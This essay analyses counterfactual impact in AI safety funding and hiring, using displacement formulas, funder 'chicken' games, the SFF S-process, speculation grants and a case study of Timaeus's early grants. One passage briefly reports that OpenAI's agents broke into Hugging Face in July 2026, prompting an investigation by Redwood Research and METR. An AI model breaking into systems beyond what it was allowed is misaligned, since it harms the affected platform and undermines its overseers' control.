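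The studies probably overstate how replaceable funding is in AI safety. A medical researcher who misses an NIH grant usually keeps a university post and has other agencies to apply to, but many AI safety groups have neither. Rowe writes that charities he worked at often received 80 percent or more of their money from a single funder. A group in that position may close if the funder turns it down.

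### Who pays for AI safety in 2026

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Most of its money has come from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Other donors gave more than $200 million of the 2025 total. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, Tuna said that more donors were joining all the time.

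In a Semafor interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) reports that Coefficient is on track to give $2 billion this year. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that about half of this is what Coefficient calls a one-off grant to GiveWell's recommended health charities. The $2 billion total therefore doesn't mean that Coefficient's AI safety budget has doubled.

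The nonprofit in TNW's headline is Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if untrustworthy. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and OpenAI brought in Redwood and another group, METR, to investigate. Coefficient had given Redwood about $36 million in November 2025. Smith asked whether infrastructure like Redwood would exist without philanthropy, and Berger said it "clearly would not".

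He is probably right about philanthropy as a whole, but Coefficient's own k depends on whether another philanthropist would have given Redwood $36 million in late 2025. Few funders of AI safety could have given that much, so q was probably low for the full sum and higher for the first few million. The investigation is a separate result with its own baseline, since without Redwood, OpenAI might have relied on METR alone or chosen somebody else.

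The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become a much larger funder. In March it pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year (Beaty 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). Only part of this will go to safety, but Berger told Smith that the foundation's interests overlap a good deal with Coefficient's, and that Coefficient also funds AI resilience, one of the foundation's main areas. For a project in the overlap, q is already higher than it was a year ago.

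Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion in May. Anthropic's seven co-founders had also pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Including Anthropic's employees, she estimated the total at roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spend 10 percent a year, that is $37 billion annually, which Berger rounds to about $40 billion. This projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned share listings and on what the shares are then worth.

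The assumption that donors will spend 10 percent a year is just as uncertain. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion held in July, Berger called it "not a crazy assumption". Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replied that even the wealthy have tended to give only about 1 to 1.5 percent a year. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of the spending goes to technical AI safety. If donors spend 10 percent of the $370 billion a year, the field gets $740 million, nearly five times what Coefficient gave it in 2025. If they spend 1.5 percent, it gets about $110 million, less than Coefficient gave that year.

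### More money, few grantmakers

More money raises q only if somebody has time to spend it. Before a foundation can replace a refused grant, someone on its staff has to find the project, check it and get it approved. Berger describes grantmakers' time as scarce in his letter, and warns that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026 because its staff may instead spend their time building new organisations that can absorb more money later. Coefficient also competes for staff with AI companies, where some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year. Two advisers to philanthropists in the technology industry likewise argue in Fortune (2026) that the existing infrastructure for large gifts widens the gap between what donors intend and what they do.

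The shortage also affects V(B), since a funder without staff to assess project B may leave the freed money unspent. Reich worries that new donors will put their wealth into donor-advised funds, which give an immediate tax deduction and set no deadline for passing the money on. Berger is less worried because he believes such funds pay out about 20 percent a year on average. Even at that rate, only about 40 percent of the money would leave the account before the critical date in the earlier 60-month model.

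With invented values, three situations compare as follows for the $100 million programme:

| Situation | q | V(B) as a share of V(A) | k | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few funders, good projects waiting | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.1% |
| Much more money, enough grantmakers | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 2.0% |
| Much more money, few grantmakers | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 1.4% |

In the second situation, the new funders find most of the good projects, so q is high. Once they have funded those, only weaker projects remain, so V(B) is low. In the third situation, a donor who can assess projects without help still has a k of 0.73, because the richer funders would have missed most of the projects she finds. If she asks a large funder's staff for advice, she uses up their time, which is the scarce resource. But if she saves them from having to assess A, they can turn to B sooner, and V(B) rises.

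Grantmaking capacity can grow quickly, though. Coefficient more than tripled its technical AI safety grants in one year after publishing a detailed call for proposals and changing its approval process, and the letter describes plans to hire about 70 people. The OpenAI Foundation is also building capacity. The third situation is therefore likely to turn into the second over time, and the projects that are easiest to assess will probably attract new funders first.

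Money that arrives later replaces only part of the effect of a grant made now. Suppose a grant this year produces a result in month 12, and a new foundation would otherwise have funded the same work two years later, with the result in month 36. In the 60-month model, the earlier result has an 80 percent chance of being in time and the later one has a 40 percent chance. Even if the new foundation was certain to fund the work, the grant keeps half its claimed effect, and the foundation can still spend its money on something else.

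### What large funders avoid

Some projects have a low q because large funders don't want to support them, however much money those funders have. Assessing a $50,000 application can take almost as much work as assessing a $1 million one, so big foundations often set minimum grant sizes. They may also avoid anything that could embarrass them or their donors. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, has withdrawn from some areas for reasons other than how much good the grants did. Berger told Smith that being weird has drawbacks but is also a healthy role for philanthropy, and he warns in his letter that working with more donors will tempt Coefficient to be more cautious.

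Other funders' refusals can also be a sign that a project is harmful. If three funders have turned a project down because they think it would help companies build more dangerous models, q is close to zero, but V(A) may well be negative, in which case a donor who goes ahead causes nearly all of the harm. A donor therefore needs to know why the others refused. It is encouraging if the grant was too small for them or politically awkward, but worrying if they read the proposal carefully and thought it would do damage.

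An independent funder can also change a project that others would have paid for anyway. A group that depends on donors with shares in Anthropic may be slower to criticise Anthropic, even if no donor asks it to hold back. If project A is worth only 80 percent as much with the other funder's money, replacing that money adds the missing 20 percent as well as project B. With a q of 0.4 and B half as valuable as A, the net value is (0.6 + 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.5))·V(A), or 0.88·V(A), compared with 0.8·V(A) if the source of the money makes no difference.

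TNW raises the concern that the budget for scrutinising AI companies increasingly depends on their value, and would shrink in a crash just when scrutiny mattered more. But a crash might slow AI development and lower the risk. A boom looks more troublesome for an independent donor. If valuations soar because AI is advancing fast, risk and safety funding rise together, so a typical safety grant has a low k in the most dangerous scenarios. The likely exception is work that the companies' shareholders would rather not fund, because its q can stay low however rich they become.

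## Funders who wait for each other and schemes for sharing costs

The displacement formula treated the other funder's decision as fixed. But the other funder may be doing the same calculation, and if each expects the other to pay, a project both want can go unfunded.

Suppose two foundations have $1 million each, and both want a $1 million team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Both value the team's work at 10 units. Each foundation also has a favourite project of its own, which it values at 6 units for $1 million and which the other foundation values at only 2. A foundation that waits spends its money on its favourite. If both pay, they split the team's cost and each puts its remaining $500,000 into its favourite, for half the value. The payoffs, with Foundation 1's first, are:

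| | Foundation 2 pays | Foundation 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Foundation 1 pays** | 14, 14 | 12, 16 |
| **Foundation 1 waits** | 16, 12 | 8, 8 |

An equilibrium is an outcome in which neither foundation could do better by changing only its own decision. In two of the equilibria here, one foundation pays the whole cost while the other waits, and each would rather be the one that waits. In another, each pays with probability two thirds, so the team gets nothing one time in nine. Game theorists call this kind of game chicken, and Manifund (2026), a platform for funding charitable projects, complains that nonprofits suffer from "funder chicken".

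Foundation 1 does better by waiting if it thinks the chance that Foundation 2 will pay is above two thirds. If each foundation thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the other will pay, both wait and neither pays. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* describes the same failure with two donors who each give to their second-favourite charity, so their shared favourite gets nothing.

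A foundation gains by waiting only because the two disagree about how much their favourites are worth. If each also valued the other's favourite at 6 units, every outcome in which the team gets its money would be worth 16 units to each, and neither would care who paid.

In reality a foundation that waits can still change its mind, but the team loses time. In the earlier 60-month model, a result due in month 12 loses 1/48 of its value for each month of delay, or about 0.21 units here. A foundation gains 4 units if the other one pays (16 instead of 12). If it was certain the other would eventually pay, it could therefore wait up to 19 months before the loss from delay exceeded that gain.

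If neither knows how long the other will hold out, there is an equilibrium in which each gives in with a chance of about 5 percent a month. At that rate, the chance of saving 4 units next month just offsets the 0.21 units lost by waiting. The team has a roughly even chance of still being without money after seven months. It has a 14 percent chance of never getting any, because after month 19 each foundation prefers to fund its favourite. On average each foundation ends up with 12 units, exactly what it would have had by paying the whole cost on the first day. (This assumes that the favourites lose nothing by waiting. If they do, the result is worse.)

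### The deworming donor

In GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014), Holden Karnofsky imagined two donors who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other will pay, the best response is to give nothing, so both have a reason to hide their plans. His ideal solution was for them to be honest and pay half each. Michelle Hutchinson replied in the comments that this assumes each trusts their own judgement more than the other's. Otherwise, one could fill the gap and the two could choose the next project together.

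That year, a donor told GiveWell in confidence that they planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), the deworming charity mentioned earlier. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor favoured $8.3 million. If GiveWell took the gift into account, it would recommend $1 million less from everyone else, and SCI would still raise $6.3 million. If the donor had said nothing and given at the end of the year, SCI would have raised $7.3 million.

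GiveWell chose the midpoint, $6.8 million, and the donor agreed. Half of the donor's $1 million was therefore extra money for SCI, and the other half displaced gifts that GiveWell could direct elsewhere. The compromise gave the donor less reason to stay silent but did not remove the incentive, since silence would have brought SCI another $500,000.

How the two sides compromise also matters. One commenter, David Barry, averaged their preferred totals, weighted by how much money each side was bringing, and got nearly the same answer, $6.77 million. But under his method, a donor who gave $1 million and claimed that SCI could use $25 million would raise the target by $4.35 million. This kind of exaggeration doesn't affect GiveWell's midpoint because it averages two outcomes, and neither changes once a preferred total exceeds $7.3 million.

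Good Ventures could have avoided such bargaining by waiting until the end of the year and topping up every charity to its exact target. GiveWell rejected this because individual donors' choices would have made no difference, and those donors would have had a reason to wait for Good Ventures. Instead, GiveWell had Good Ventures announce its grants before most people gave.

In 2015 Coefficient Giving discussed a more general rule called splitting, under which a large donor commits to a fixed percentage of a charity's gap. A small donor's extra dollar then adds a full dollar that year. But *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that unfilled gaps can carry over to the next year. Suppose the large donor pays half of the remaining gap each year. A $1 million gift today makes next year's gap $1 million smaller, so the large donor gives $500,000 less next year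 and $250,000 less the year after, which cancels three quarters of the gift within two years. GiveWell had acknowledged a link between years in 2014, but thought it weak because circumstances change so much from year to year.

In *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, the large funder reasoned that filling the gaps completely would make its own dollars do slightly more good and other people's dollars do less, and guessed that the loss would be bigger. Whether that guess is right depends on where small donors would give instead. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman objected that nobody had started acting strategically, so there was no need to treat small donors as opponents. He also questioned what a fair share means when one donor is so much larger than the rest. His first objection seems right for people who give a few hundred dollars and never think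 about Good Ventures, but it is much weaker for AI safety, where a handful of professional funders watch each other closely.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly gives away money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has a procedure that makes evaluators reveal their preferences before anyone commits money. It calls this the S-process, for "simulation process", and it works roughly as follows:

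1. Each evaluator, or recommender, enters a marginal value function for every applicant. This is a curve giving the value of one more dollar at each level of funding.
2. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
3. The funder enters similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each one directs.
4. An algorithm gives the recommenders turns. At each turn, it assigns a small sum from one recommender's budget to whichever applicant that recommender's curves now rank highest, counting the money already assigned by others.
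5. The funder looks at the result and can make final adjustments.

For example, suppose two recommenders each direct $200,000, in steps of $100,000. Both value the first $100,000 for project A at 10 and the second at 7. The first recommender values the first $100,000 for project B at 6 and the second at 5, and the second recommender values project C the same way. The first recommender starts by directing $100,000 to A. The second then does the same, because another $100,000 for A is worth 7 and the first $100,000 for C is worth only 6. The first recommender directs their remaining $100,000 to B, and the second directs theirs to C. They have split the cost of A equally without negotiating.

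The funder can also see what an extra million dollars would pay for, given everyone's current curves. Funders can rarely look up a baseline like this, and here it covers only money inside the round.

A recommender can still gain by understating her interest. If the first recommender reports that A is worth only 4 and then 3, all of her $200,000 goes to B, the other recommender pays for all of A, and C gets nothing. If both understate in this way, A gets nothing, just as when both foundations wait. A recommender also has some reason to expect someone else to pay, because the process favours projects that excite at least one person. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports a $1.6 million recommendation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 97 percent of which came from one panel of three people.

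Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process, told Austin Chen of Manifund that people may avoid ranking an organisation highly because they expect others to fund it. This is one reason he wants the funder to move last and check for this behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a recommender in four rounds, thinks honest play works well enough and that anyone gaming the system would be obvious. That may be true of a recommender who praises a project in meetings and then ranks it low. But someone who ranks a project low because they expect others to fund it submits the same numbers as someone who honestly thinks little of it, and there is little time to tell them apart. Mowshowitz says the 2026 round had over 200 applications and recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on it, which is less than nine minutes per application.

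The S-process also can't stop recommenders from waiting for funders outside it. A commenter on Manifund's article recalled reading that SFF's grantmakers were less likely to fund something if they thought Coefficient would. SFF now offers part of its money as matching pledges, which pay out only if other donors give too, so an outside donor who waits for SFF to pay risks losing the match. These pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million SFF recommended in 2025. The algorithm favours applicants who accept a pledge because it should attract outside money, but the pledge adds no outside money if those donors would have given anyway.

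### Speculation grants

An S-process round takes six to eight months. To get money out faster, SFF lets about 40 people, called speculators, approve grants before the round finishes, sometimes within a week. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* gives the rule for combining the two sources of money. If an organisation has already received Y dollars and the round recommends a total of Z, SFF pays a further

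max(0, Z − Y)

so the organisation ends up with whichever is larger. A $50,000 speculation grant followed by a $200,000 recommendation brings $50,000 forward and leaves the total at $200,000.

Speculators get their budgets back according to how well the recommenders later rate their grants. In SFF's example, Alice has $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant, which leaves her $150,000. The recommenders value the grant at $33,000, on a scale where the best dollar in the round counts as $1. Tallinn has set aside enough to return three times the rated value of all such grants, so Alice gets $99,000 and her budget rises to $249,000. Her budget grows whenever a grant's rated value is more than a third of the amount granted. If Alice is also a recommender, the calculation leaves out her ratings.

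This removes the usual reason for waiting, which is that whoever pays first has less left. But Alice earns as much for funding an organisation that the round was certain to fund as for saving an equally good one from closing, because her reward depends on the claimed effect and not on k. If she wants a larger budget, she should predict what the recommenders will like, even though her money would often make more difference to good projects that they overlook.

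In 2025 the speculators' grants exceeded the round's final recommendations by only $0.59 million, and $6.15 million of the recommended money had already gone out early. Many of the organisations that received early grants might never have reached the recommenders without them, because SFF guarantees an applicant a place in the round only if a speculator has backed it. Over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had such backing. The 2025 amounts therefore don't show that at least nine tenths of the early money would have come anyway.

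Organisations also come to rely on the early money. Habryka told Chen that in 2026 SFF blocked speculation grants to all advocacy organisations, which delayed between $3 million and $10 million for about 25 groups. He gave this as the main reason for starting a rival, so his account is not neutral.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched that rival, Lightcone Commons, in July 2026. It uses a version of the S-process for many funders at once, with about $20 million expected in the first round. Each funder lists what it would pay for and in what order, or defers to evaluators who have made such lists. Funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets in the round, up to the amount each wants it to receive.

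Suppose one funder with $3 million wants a project to get up to $100,000, and another with $1 million wants it to get $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller pays $25,000, plus the remaining $50,000. The deworming donor could have made a similar deal, sharing the cost up to GiveWell's limit and paying alone for anything beyond it.

A funder inside the round gains nothing by announcing its decision late, because the others can respond to any change in a budget or list, and the round ends only when everyone approves the result. But the larger funder could leave the project off its list and let the smaller one pay the full $150,000. It could also bring only $1 million to the round and give away its other $2 million privately, which would cut its share of the first $100,000 from $75,000 to $50,000. Funders who stay out of the round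 can still wait to see what it pays for.

Mowshowitz recommends the platform, but he is one of its evaluators, who earn 2 percent of the money that goes through them. The first recommendations are due in late October, so there is no evidence yet on how often funders hold back.

For urgent cases, funders can give individuals a budget for immediate grants. If one of these grantors pays a project $10,000 early, the first $10,000 that the round assigns to the project restores the grantor's budget. By default, the grantor gets back no more than they spent. If the round supports 70 percent of such grants in full and rejects the rest, the budget shrinks by 30 percent each time the grantor spends it, unless a funder tops it up. Grantors therefore have even more reason to make safe choices than under SFF's scheme, where a few highly rated grants can make up for several failures.

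### What the first grant to Timaeus achieved

Manifund cites Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure develops inside neural networks during training, as its example of successful early giving. Timaeus began as a planned six-month project and got its first research money from Manifund's regrantors, individuals who each decide how to give away a budget.

| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
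| August 2023 | Manifund regrantors | $143,000 |
| Late 2023 | SFF, including a small Lightspeed grant | $455,000 |
| 2024 | Manifund and SFF | Further grants |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $2 million and $1.5 million |
| 2025 | SFF | $276,000, including $206,000 in matching pledges |
| June 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $160 million |

The 2023 figure for SFF combines $426,000 from its own round with $29,400 through Lightspeed Grants, a related programme (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Timaeus announced in June that it was merging into Resolution. Manifund attributes roughly half of Resolution's founding team to Timaeus and half to the UK's AI Security Institute.

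Manifund credits Timaeus with 20 percent of the Resolution grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 it says Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives a 53-fold return. Manifund reasons that if the first grant of $143,000 were a stake in a startup, it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund's regranting programme has spent in total.

The 20 percent is a judgement, and the return is proportional to it. Crediting Timaeus with half of Resolution gives a return of 133, and crediting it with 5 percent gives 13. The comparison with a startup also leaves out dilution. Investors from 2023 would own a smaller part of the company after it sold new shares in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If it sold 20 percent each year, the return would fall from 53 to 27. Manifund chose this grant because of how it turned out, and suggests it may be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this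 measure, so the return is weak evidence of what a typical early grant achieves.

Even a perfectly calculated return would measure how highly other funders later rated the team. That is enough for an investor, who wants a higher valuation. A donor wants to reduce risk from AI, and Coefficient's $160 million is a cost of achieving that. Without Resolution, Coefficient would presumably have spent the money on something else.

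The larger gap is the lack of a baseline for what would have happened without the grant. Jesse Hoogland, the founder of Timaeus, told Manifund that the money "meant that we could start months earlier than we otherwise would have". By his account, the grant mostly sped up the work. If it brought everything forward by three months and changed nothing else, k in the 60-month model would be about 0.1. SFF gave three times as much a few months later, which also suggests that Timaeus could have found money elsewhere, although having a team already at work may have helped persuade SFF.

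The project probably had some chance of dying without the first grant. Suppose that chance was 20 percent, and that the $32 million does 20 percent more good at Resolution than in Coefficient's other grants. The first grant then did as much good as $1.28 million of ordinary Coefficient grantmaking ($32 million × 0.2 × 0.2), nine times what it cost. If the chance was 2 percent, the figure falls to $128,000, slightly less than the grant. The later funding is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to judge which estimate is closer to the truth. Manifund could learn more by finding out how many similar teams that failed to raise money in 2023 started anyway, and how much later.

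Manifund would like early funders to be able to sell their share of a project's success and reinvest the proceeds. A commenter on its article suggested a simpler scheme. If a small funder gives a project $50,000 and Coefficient later gives it $500,000, the project would repay the small funder's $50,000 out of the later grant. Small funders now have a reason to avoid projects that they expect Coefficient to support, and repayment would give them a reason to back those projects. The commenter thought this would be useful if small funders are faster and do more good per dollar.

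Repayment of this kind mainly lets projects start sooner, and it takes little money because the same $50,000 can start one project after another. It doesn't help projects that Coefficient will never fund, which are the ones where a small donor's money is hardest to replace.

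## Researchers who would have been hired anyway

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, used the example of the replaceable surgeon in an early argument that it partly withdrew in 2015. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, Benjamin Todd complained that readers were using the argument to conclude that their impact in a job was roughly zero. The surgeon example shows only that the impact is smaller than it looks, and a large impact could be halved and still be large.

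Todd gave several reasons why the reduction may be modest. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary. The person it hires is normally its top candidate and may be much better than the next. The runner-up is also free to do something useful elsewhere. Todd apologised for being unclear about this, because some readers may have turned away from valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours. He suggested that anyone who wants to know how replaceable they are could ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them.

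### Would she have come anyway, and who else would have done the job?

Suppose a recruiter persuades a software engineer to join a team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The recruiter's impact depends on whether she would have entered AI safety without the call, and on whether somebody as good would have filled the post. Let a be the probability that she would have entered anyway, q the probability that somebody else would have filled the post, and r that person's output as a share of hers. Then

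k = (1 − a)(1 − q·r)

If a is 0.5, q is 0.7 and r is 0.8, then k = 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.22. This raises the break-even risk for the $100 million programme described earlier from 1 percent to about 4.5 percent.

The formula assumes that the displaced candidate contributes nothing elsewhere. If he takes another job where he adds a share c of what the engineer produces, the second bracket becomes 1 − q·r + q·c. With c at 0.4, k rises to 0.36 and the break-even risk falls to 2.8 percent. This is the same as the displacement formula for grants, except that a displaced researcher, unlike a displaced dollar, may be better or worse than the one who took his place.

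Someone choosing her own career doesn't need *a*, because she decides whether to enter. She subtracts the good she would do in her next-best job instead.

### Where the runner-up goes

*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* follows a chain of software developers through three charities. The first charity's runner-up goes to the second and does better than the developer it would otherwise have hired. That developer goes to the third, and displaces somebody who wasn't really qualified. To put numbers on such a chain, suppose Ana enters AI safety, where three organisations each have one post, and each person produces the same amount wherever they work:

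| Post | Without Ana | With Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation X | Ben, 9 units | Ana, 10 units |
| Organisation Y | Carl, 7 units | Ben, 9 units |
| Organisation Z | Dana, 4 units | Carl, 7 units |
| Total | 20 units | 26 units |

Comparing Ana only with Ben gives her credit for 1 unit. Her counterfactual impact is 6 units, because everyone between Ana and Dana still has a job and the field has Ana instead of Dana. Baseball analysts similarly rate players against the substitute a team could easily call up. Some effective altruists have suggested judging career choices by "impact above replacement" instead of by the gap to the runner-up.

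That works well here because the three posts are equally important. If work at X counts three times as much as work at Z, and work at Y twice as much, Ana produces 30 units and the field gains 10, so k falls from 0.6 to about 0.33. The best people take the most important posts in both columns, and the large improvements happen at the less important posts.

If there is a fourth post that nobody would otherwise have filled, Dana takes it and the field gains all 10 of Ana's units. According to the same essay, such posts may require someone with a rare skill, such as a machine learning expert who will accept a government salary, or someone who already has a security clearance when an emergency leaves no time for normal recruitment. They may also be badly paid, dangerous or exhausting, and the essay warns candidates to find out why nobody else wants a job before they take it.

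Displaced people can also leave AI safety. If Ben loses the post at X and goes to an animal charity, somebody who cares only about AI risk should count the 1-unit difference between Ana and Ben. Even people who share a goal at the top of the chain may have different priorities, and the further down the chain goes, the less likely the displaced person is to work on AI safety at all. If Ben instead joins a team that makes AI models more capable and does 3 units of harm there, hiring Ana leaves the world 2 units worse off. Organisations know who their runners-up were and could look up where they work a year later. This would take little effort and would be similar to GiveWell's occasional checks on programmes it declined to fund.

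### What one more researcher or one more post adds

Following individual candidates becomes hopeless in a field with thousands of people, but supply and demand give the average result. Suppose that for every $1,000 by which annual pay falls, employers create d more posts and s people leave for other fields. Now one more researcher arrives, willing to work for roughly the current salary. Pay falls until there is a place for her. If it falls by x thousand dollars, new posts provide d·x of that place and departures provide s·x, so d·x + s·x = 1 and x = 1/(d + s). Departures only make room for her, so total employment rises by the new posts alone:

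d / (d + s)

Suppose instead that a funder creates one more post. Pay rises by x, other employers cut d·x posts, and s·x people enter the field. Together they provide one person for the new post, but only the entrants add to the total, so employment rises by

s / (d + s)

If d is 30 and s is 10, an extra researcher adds 0.75 of a job and lowers annual pay by $25, while an extra post adds 0.25 of a job.

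| Situation | One more researcher adds | One more post adds |
|---|---|---|
| The number of posts is fixed (d = 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Employers and workers respond equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The number of researchers is fixed (s = 0) | 1 | 0 |

In this model, the two effects always sum to 1, so if nearly everyone recruiters bring in adds one researcher to the total, funders who create posts are mostly taking staff from each other. The *binding constraint* is the input whose shortage limits output, and talent and posts can't both be the main shortage for a given kind of job.

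80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* gives rough estimates of how many jobs one entrant adds in several professions. Entering a British training scheme for doctors or barristers adds close to zero, because the number of places is roughly fixed. The figure is probably below 0.5 in banking and consultancy, because people can easily move to other work when pay falls. For charities, it may be between 0.5 and 1. The article links this to a point made by Paul Christiano, the RLHF researcher quoted earlier, that people choose jobs partly for the good they do. Workers who care about the cause stay when pay drops, so s is small and a newcomer pushes fewer of them out. At an organisation that can't find enough people who meet its criteria, the article puts the figure close to 1.

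A single extra applicant usually doesn't change an employer's plans, but occasionally one does change a decision, and 80,000 Hours argues that this averages out. If 1,000 applicants lead to 400 more jobs, each applicant adds 0.4 jobs in expectation.

Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, pointed out that some firms don't have a set number of vacancies. Jane Street, a trading firm, hired everyone who met its standard, so if a qualified applicant stayed away, it had one fewer employee. Christiano replied in the comments that something must determine the standard. As a field fills up, each additional hire is worth less to the firm, so the firm raises its standard and the total number of hires drifts back towards what supply and demand predict. Kuhn can be right in the short run and Christiano in the long run. If the critical date for AI is only a few years away, the standard may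 not have time to rise, and a qualified entrant will add closer to a full researcher than the long-run formula implies.

Nobody seems to have measured d and s, the elasticities of demand and supply, for AI safety, and estimates for other professions can differ widely. 80,000 Hours cites two studies of how strongly the supply of nurses to a hospital responds to pay. One found an elasticity (the percentage change in supply for a 1 percent change in pay) of 1.3 to 3.8, and the other found 0.1. If the elasticity of demand were 1, an extra nurse would raise total employment by 0.2 to 0.4 of a job using the first study's estimates and by 0.9 using the second's.

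### Experiments and wage data

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested whether helping some people find work takes jobs from others. They randomly assigned each of 235 French labour markets a share of eligible young graduates to be offered intensive job counselling (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent), then randomly chose which graduates would get the offer. This gave them two comparison groups: graduates without an offer in markets where others got one, and graduates in markets where nobody did.

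After eight months, graduates offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than neighbours who weren't, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. But those neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than graduates in places without the programme. That leaves 0.4 of the 2.5 points, a k of 0.16, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In very competitive job markets, the neighbours were 7.7 points worse off. After a year, graduates offered the programme no longer had an advantage over their neighbours.

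An ordinary trial, which compares people with and without counselling in the same town, would have counted the full 2.5 points as a success. The k is also low partly because only 35 percent of those offered counselling took it up, so many in the treated group faced tougher competition without getting help. AI safety jobs need rarer skills than a typical French graduate has, but a course that polishes CVs for a fixed number of junior posts would have the same problem.

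The closest evidence on extra posts comes from government research budgets. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, noted that most research spending goes on pay, and that the number of scientists responds little to pay (a low s). He found that American government spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that conventional estimates of what the spending achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Relative to those estimates, k would be between 0.67 and 0.77.

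Government money also made scientists more expensive for firms that received none of it, which reduced private research. A safety funder might welcome that effect if the private research makes AI models more capable, but would gain very little if the scientists came from another safety group. In *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, Wilson similarly found that between 1981 and 2004, tax credits raised research spending in the American states that offered them, but nearly all of the increase came from other states.

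### How much better is the first choice?

Even with a fixed number of posts, a new candidate can improve the quality of the people in them. Suppose 20 candidates apply for a job and their selection scores follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes human height. On average, the top scorer is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean and the runner-up is 1.41 above it, a gap of 0.46. (The standard deviation measures spread. About two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean.)

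But scores predict performance imperfectly. If their correlation is 0.5, the expected gap in performance is half as large, about 0.23 standard deviations, and the runner-up would have been the better hire roughly 43 percent of the time. If one standard deviation equals 40 percent of an average researcher's output, the first choice produces 137 percent of the average and the runner-up 128 percent. This makes r about 0.93 in the formula from the start of this section.

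Research output may be much more unequal than that. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) compared the normal distribution with a log-normal one, in which most people produce little and a few produce a great deal, as with academic citations. As the pool of candidates grows in its simulations, the gap between the top two levels out at around 0.3 standard deviations under the normal distribution but keeps growing under the log-normal one. 80,000 Hours therefore suggested that heavy competition can make the best candidate less replaceable.

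That is true of the absolute gap, but k depends on the relative gap. Suppose the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 1, so that a candidate one standard deviation above the mean produces 2.7 times as much as the typical candidate. With 20 candidates and perfect selection, the runner-up is on average 0.46 standard deviations behind the winner, and a runner-up that far behind produces 63 percent as much. With 100 candidates, the average gap is 0.36, and the runner-up produces 70 percent as much. More applicants therefore raise the winner's output but reduce the share of it that would be lost if the runner-up were hired instead. If selection scores correlate only 0.5 with the logarithm of output, the runner-up among 20 produces about 79 percent as much as the winner.

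When an organisation hires several people at once, hiring the last of them makes less difference because the next candidate is a closer substitute. In the log-normal simulations, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates was a twentieth of the gap between the first and second.

Employers' estimates are higher. One participant in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (Ball, 2025), a discussion of recruitment in effective altruism, cited a survey that asked the movement's leaders how much more they valued their first choice for a job than their second. The median answer was $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. Ball put little weight on the survey because she understood that only seven people had answered it. Another participant estimated that the gap was about a third of the job's total value. This would mean that an employer should be as happy with its first choice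 working two thirds of the time as with its second choice working full-time, and he found that hard to believe for most jobs.

His scepticism seems right. Even in the log-normal example, a third roughly corresponds to a correlation of 0.9 between scores and performance, and a few interviews and a work test probably predict performance far less well. He also suspected that organisations might pick three or four different winners if they ran the same hiring round five times with different questions. The survey respondents had seen only their first choice do the job, so they had to imagine how the second would have done.

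### Which posts are hard to fill in 2026

Ball had applied for about 25 jobs since January 2025. Each attracted hundreds of applicants, and one attracted more than 1,200. She asked whether the movement could still claim to be short of talent. Someone who replied to her post suggested that at least 800 of the 1,200 applications were hopeless or automated. Another participant's organisation had advertised 3,000 jobs (apparently in animal advocacy) between 2021 and 2024, and had to repost 18 percent of the high-impact jobs, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest. An AI safety job board could publish its own repost rate, which would be better evidence about q than the number of applicants.

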